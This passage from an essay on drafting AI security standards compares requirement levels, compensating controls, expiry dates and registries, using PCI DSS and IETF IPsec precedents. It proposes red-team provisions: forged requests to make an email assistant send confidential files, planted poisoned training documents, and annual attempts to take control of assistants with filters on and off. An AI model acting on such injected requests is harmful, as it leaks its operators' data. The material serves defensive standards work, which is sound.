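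An organisation can therefore leave out a control and still conform, as long as it writes down its reasons. This is close to an IETF SHOULD, except that an IETF SHOULD does not require a written record. A drafter could apply the same idea to sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools but takes work to maintain: "The System Operator shall run the assistant in a sandbox, or shall record why it does not, what it does instead and which manager agreed."

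However, a poor reason may satisfy the requirement as well as a good one. An organisation can write that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary, but that assessment may also rest on thin evidence. The certificate alone doesn't show which controls the supplier left out, so a careful customer should ask for the Statement of Applicability.

Drafters can reduce the problem by limiting which reasons count. *PCI DSS v4.0*, the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council's security standard for companies that handle card payments, allows "compensating controls", which are substitutes for a required control. An organisation can use one only if a constraint prevents it from meeting the requirement as stated. The sandbox provision could similarly accept only one reason, that the assistant has to control another program on the same computer. An assessor could check whether that was true.

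PCI DSS also lets companies decide how often to carry out some required tasks, but they must support the choice with a documented risk analysis, according to PCI SSC's *Just Published*. The council provides recommended frequencies. The blanks in NIST's SP 800-53 give organisations similar freedom, but a blank by itself doesn't require them to justify the number they enter.

### Allow an equivalent

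Version 4.0 of PCI DSS introduced a "customized approach" for companies that could meet a requirement but prefer another method. They may ignore the wording of the requirement if they achieve the objective printed with it. Goodspeed (2022), in *PCI DSS v4.0*, sets out what such a company has to do:

1. Describe its control and explain how it meets the objective.
2. Analyse the risk and show that the control protects at least as well as the stated requirement.
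3. Test the control and record the results.
4. Describe how it will monitor the control and keep it effective.

An assessor then studies the documents, and designs and runs new tests for that control. WithPCI's *12.3.2 A targeted risk analysis is performed for each PCI DSS requirement*, a page that reproduces part of the standard, adds that senior management has to approve the evidence. The company has to repeat the risk analysis at least every 12 months. Later guidance from PCI SSC bars assessors from assessing a control they helped design or implement.

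The procedure suits a control whose effectiveness is known, but it works badly when the evidence is thin, because the company has to show that its method is as good as a control nobody has measured. If a required filter might stop 5% of attacks or 50%, a company could defend almost any substitute as equivalent, and an assessor would have no firm basis for disagreeing.

A committee can name one method and allow any substitute that does at least as well on the same test. For data screening, it might write, "The Developer shall screen its training data with the method in Annex B, or with any method that finds at least as many of the planted documents in Annex C." If the method in Annex B finds 900 of 1,000 planted documents, a substitute has to find at least 900. The comparison is simple, but it holds only for poison that resembles the planted documents, and an attacker who has read Annex C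 will write something different.

### Require the evidence

A committee can leave a control at SHOULD and use SHALL for testing it and reporting the results. The customized approach requires a company to test its control and give the results to the assessor, but the people who write the standard may never see them.

American health insurance has a version in which the results are shared more widely. In 2012 Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying for replacement heart valves that doctors insert through an artery. It paid only if hospitals reported their patients' outcomes to a national registry. Patients could have the treatment while researchers were still learning how well it worked.

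A committee might be unsure whether employees would notice if the email assistant was about to send confidential files to a stranger. The committee could write: "The System Operator should have an employee approve any message that sends confidential files outside the company. Every System Operator shall send its assistant 20 forged requests for a dummy file each year and report how many succeeded."

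The requirement applies to every company because, if it applied only to those with an approval step, a company could avoid the test by not having one. Having every company run the test also lets the committee compare companies that have the step with companies that don't.

Pooling makes the reports far more useful. If ten of the 20 requests succeed at one company, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 72%. If half of 2,000 requests succeed across 100 similar companies, the range narrows to between about 48% and 52%. Real companies differ, so the range would be wider. Those with an approval step may also be more careful in other ways, but the committee would still know much more than it does now.

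It should also publish in advance which results would change the level. For example, it could commit to proposing a SHALL if approval stops at least half of the requests that would otherwise succeed, and a MAY if it stops fewer than a tenth. Members can debate the exact thresholds, but they should do so before they see the data. Otherwise the supporters of a control can explain away a disappointing result, as Herley warned.

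Requiring companies to run tests and report the results fails if they make the tests easy or nobody reads the reports. A committee of volunteers would struggle to process thousands of reports, so the requirement has to name an organisation that will. Companies may also fear that a customer or a court will see an embarrassing figure. The organisation could publish only totals, but that would make individual reports harder for outsiders to check.

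### Say which way the level is heading

Some IETF documents add a plus or minus sign to the usual words. They concern IPsec, a group of protocols that encrypt internet traffic, for instance between a company's office and an employee's laptop. Two computers can use IPsec together only if both support the same encryption algorithm, so the IETF makes some algorithms mandatory for developers to build in. Eastlake (2005), in *RFC 4305*, defined three extra terms:

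- SHOULD+ means SHOULD, but the algorithm will probably become a MUST.
- SHOULD- means SHOULD, but the algorithm will probably drop to MAY or lower.
- MUST- means MUST, but the authors expect the requirement to end at some point.

The sign doesn't alter a developer's present obligation. It is a forecast that helps the developer plan.

The encryption algorithm Triple DES shows how this works over time. Eastlake's document had three successors: *RFC 4835* (Manral, 2007), *RFC 7321* (McGrew and Hoffman, 2014) and *RFC 8221* (Wouters, Migault and colleagues, 2017).

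| Date | Document | Level of Triple DES | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Eastlake | MUST- | The newer algorithm AES enters at SHOULD+ |
| April 2007 | Manral | MUST- | AES rises to MUST |
| August 2014 | McGrew and Hoffman | MAY | Triple DES is slower than AES and leaks information if one key encrypts too much data; it stays only for compatibility with older systems |
| October 2017 | Wouters and colleagues | SHOULD NOT | A more modern alternative to AES is available |

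Developers had more than eight years' notice before the requirement ended, and its replacement was mandatory for the last seven of those years. The slow pace was deliberate, because a sudden ban would leave some computers with no algorithm in common. Wouters and colleagues expect an algorithm to start at SHOULD, and to fall from MUST to MUST- or SHOULD before anyone prohibits it, unless strong security reasons justify moving faster.

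The forecasts were right about half the time for promotions and every time for demotions. *RFC 8247* (Nir, Kivinen and colleagues, 2017) revised the corresponding list for IKEv2, the protocol that agrees the keys for IPsec. Across the two series, later editions settled eight SHOULD+ entries, four of which became MUST. All three MUST- entries that later editions changed were demoted, and they fell further than developers might have expected. Nir and colleagues wrote that a MUST- algorithm could reasonably be expected to remain at least a SHOULD-, yet the same document cut Triple DES to MAY and an old method of agreeing keys to SHOULD NOT.

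Researchers keep finding weaknesses in old algorithms, so a forecast of decline is fairly safe, but a promotion also depends on whether developers adopt the algorithm. McGrew and Hoffman lowered AES-XCBC from SHOULD+ to SHOULD because few had deployed it.

An AI standard could use the plus and minus signs for model files: "Developers MUST- publish a hash of each file and SHOULD+ sign it." A committee can reasonably expect signatures, the stronger method, to replace separate hashes. ETSI's drafting rules have no such signs, but a committee could state the same expectation in an informative note.

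Plus and minus signs, as in SHOULD+, work less well for a prompt-injection filter because nobody knows whether its requirement level should rise or fall. If a committee guesses SHOULD+, suppliers will invest in filters and then have a reason to lobby for the requirement to become mandatory.

### Expiry dates and lists that change quickly

ISO's rules call for a review of each standard at least every five years, but a review need not lead to a revision. The first two editions of ISO/IEC 17007, the drafting guide, were 17 years apart. ETSI took about four years to produce the current edition of its standard for consumer devices. AI developers release new models much more often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, then Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 by September 2026. At that pace, it would release about 14 new models between editions of a standard revised every four years.

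An expiry date makes a requirement lapse unless the committee renews it, for example: "This provision becomes a recommendation on 31 December 2029 unless the committee has renewed it." An expiry date can justify requiring a control early. In the earlier example, the filter cost £1,000 a year and the requirement would take eight years to remove. Waiting was better because the expected waste of £7,500 exceeded the expected gain of £4,000. If the requirement expires after three years, the expected waste falls to £2,250, so acting now is better, provided that the committee renews a useful requirement in time.

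Committees may renew an expiring requirement out of habit, however, or let a good one lapse because nobody arranged a meeting. An expiry date is therefore a poor choice for a requirement on published hashes, where the evidence is strong and a lapse would do more harm than an outdated rule. It also has no effect on a law that has copied the requirement without the date.

Companies need time to adapt when a standards body retires a version. When PCI SSC replaced version 4.0 of its standard with 4.0.1, it kept both in force for a while and announced that it would retire 4.0 on 31 December 2024. OWASP locks each version of its AI standard after release and recommends including the version number when citing a requirement. A contract that does this keeps the same meaning when OWASP edits the text.

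Drafters can also put the parts that go out of date fastest in a separate document. Eastlake explained that the algorithms for IPsec were in their own document so that only that document would need updating. This made revision easier, but updates were still irregular, with gaps of 16 months, more than seven years and three years between editions. Nir and colleagues replaced the algorithm list for IKEv2 after nearly twelve years.

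The 2017 documents also caused trouble by not mentioning some old algorithms that had fallen out of use, which left them at MAY by default. *RFC 9395* (Wouters, 2023) deprecated them six years later. A committee that keeps a separate list should therefore check every entry at each review, including the ones nobody has complained about.

*RFC 9904* (Hardaker and Kumari, 2025) later moved the levels for another protocol, DNSSEC, into an online registry. DNSSEC lets computers check that internet address records are genuine. An expert can add an algorithm at MAY fairly quickly if a public specification exists. Adding one at any other level, or changing an existing level, still requires the IETF's full approval process, which includes wide review.

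An AI standard could divide its content the same way. The body would contain the requirement "The tester shall include every attack listed in the registry on the day of the test," and specialists would add new attacks as they found them. But here the quick procedure would create obligations, because each new entry adds to what companies must do. The committee would need to limit how fast the registry can grow, perhaps by making new attacks mandatory in tests only after 90 days, though attackers could also use that time.

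### One filter, two provisions

The simplest provision on prompt-injection filters, "The System Operator shall use a prompt-injection filter," is a bad one. It applies even to an assistant that only sorts mail into folders. A list of ten forbidden phrases would probably satisfy it, and a company could conform for years without learning whether its filter had stopped any attacks.

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has a more careful rule with some of the same problems. It requires companies to validate untrusted input before passing it to a generative AI model, and to block or sanitise the input if they detect malicious patterns such as prompt injection. The rule applies at all four FINOS sensitivity levels but sets no minimum detection rate. Companies only have to block or sanitise what they detect, so they can comply with a filter that detects almost nothing.

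A better version combines a condition with a duty to produce evidence:

> Where an AI system reads text that an outsider can write, and can send messages or make payments without an employee's approval:
>
> a) the System Operator should filter that text for prompt injection;
>
> b) before first use and once a year, the System Operator shall have a tester who knows the system's defences make at least 100 attempts to take control of it;
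>
> c) if the system has a filter, the tester shall make half the attempts with it switched off; and
>
> d) the System Operator shall report the successes with and without the filter, and the number of genuine messages the filter held back that month, to the body named in Annex A.

The condition excludes the assistant that sorts mail. A company can also fall outside it by having employees approve every message and payment, which may be cheaper if there are only a few a day. A company that the condition covers can still go without a filter, but it must know how easily an outsider can take over its assistant.

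Switching the filter off for half of the attempts separates its effect from the model's own resistance. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed without a filter and 5% with one. A single company would see about five successes without the filter and two or three with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Two hundred companies would together see about 1,000 and 500. If the two totals were almost equal, the committee would have good reason to lower the filter requirement to MAY.

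The cost of testing is the main objection to this version. At £800 a day, an annual two-day test costs £1,600, more than the £1,000 filter in the earlier example. The committee could let a supplier commission one test for all customers who use the same configuration. The supplier would want a good result, so the provision should require an independent tester and a report of every test.

### Do these devices excuse weak organisations?

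A company with poor security may also be bad at judging risk, and a manager who wants to save money can find a reason not to adopt a control. Critics can fairly say that an unconditional SHALL at least gives such a company something definite to do.

PCI SSC says its customized approach is for "risk-mature" organisations, which have people trained to analyse complex risks and which monitor those risks consistently. It warns that the approach isn't a way around a requirement a company has failed to meet. A company that needs an assessor's help to design its own control may be a poor candidate, because it may struggle to maintain the control.

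But the council lets each company decide whether to use the customized approach, and weak companies don't always recognise that they are weak. The assessment rules are a better safeguard. According to WithPCI, a company that assesses itself can't use the approach, so somebody else has to examine the reasons and test the control. EN 304 223 doesn't name an assessor, so a committee that copied the customized approach into it would lose this safeguard unless it also added independent assessment.

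The objection also applies more to some of these options than to others. A company can invent a reason or exaggerate how closely an alternative matches the required measure, but it can't easily deny that its assistant makes payments, and it can't change an expiry date. Conditions based on visible facts are therefore safer than provisions that rely on a company's explanation, especially where many of the companies are small and nobody inspects them.

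Requiring a company to record its reason for not following a provision is stricter than a plain SHOULD, which ETSI's rules let a company ignore without explanation, but weaker than a SHALL for a control that works. A committee should not offer this option for published hashes or a limit on payments, because a company that wants to opt out of those controls is more likely to be saving money than to have found something better.

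When the evidence for a control is weak, a simple default helps small firms that have no one to write a risk analysis. PCI DSS keeps its defined requirements for companies that want specific directions, and only those that choose another method have to do the extra work. The committee can also count how many companies depart from the default. If four in five decline a control, either it doesn't suit them or declining is too easy, and the committee should be able to tell which by reading a sample of the written reasons.
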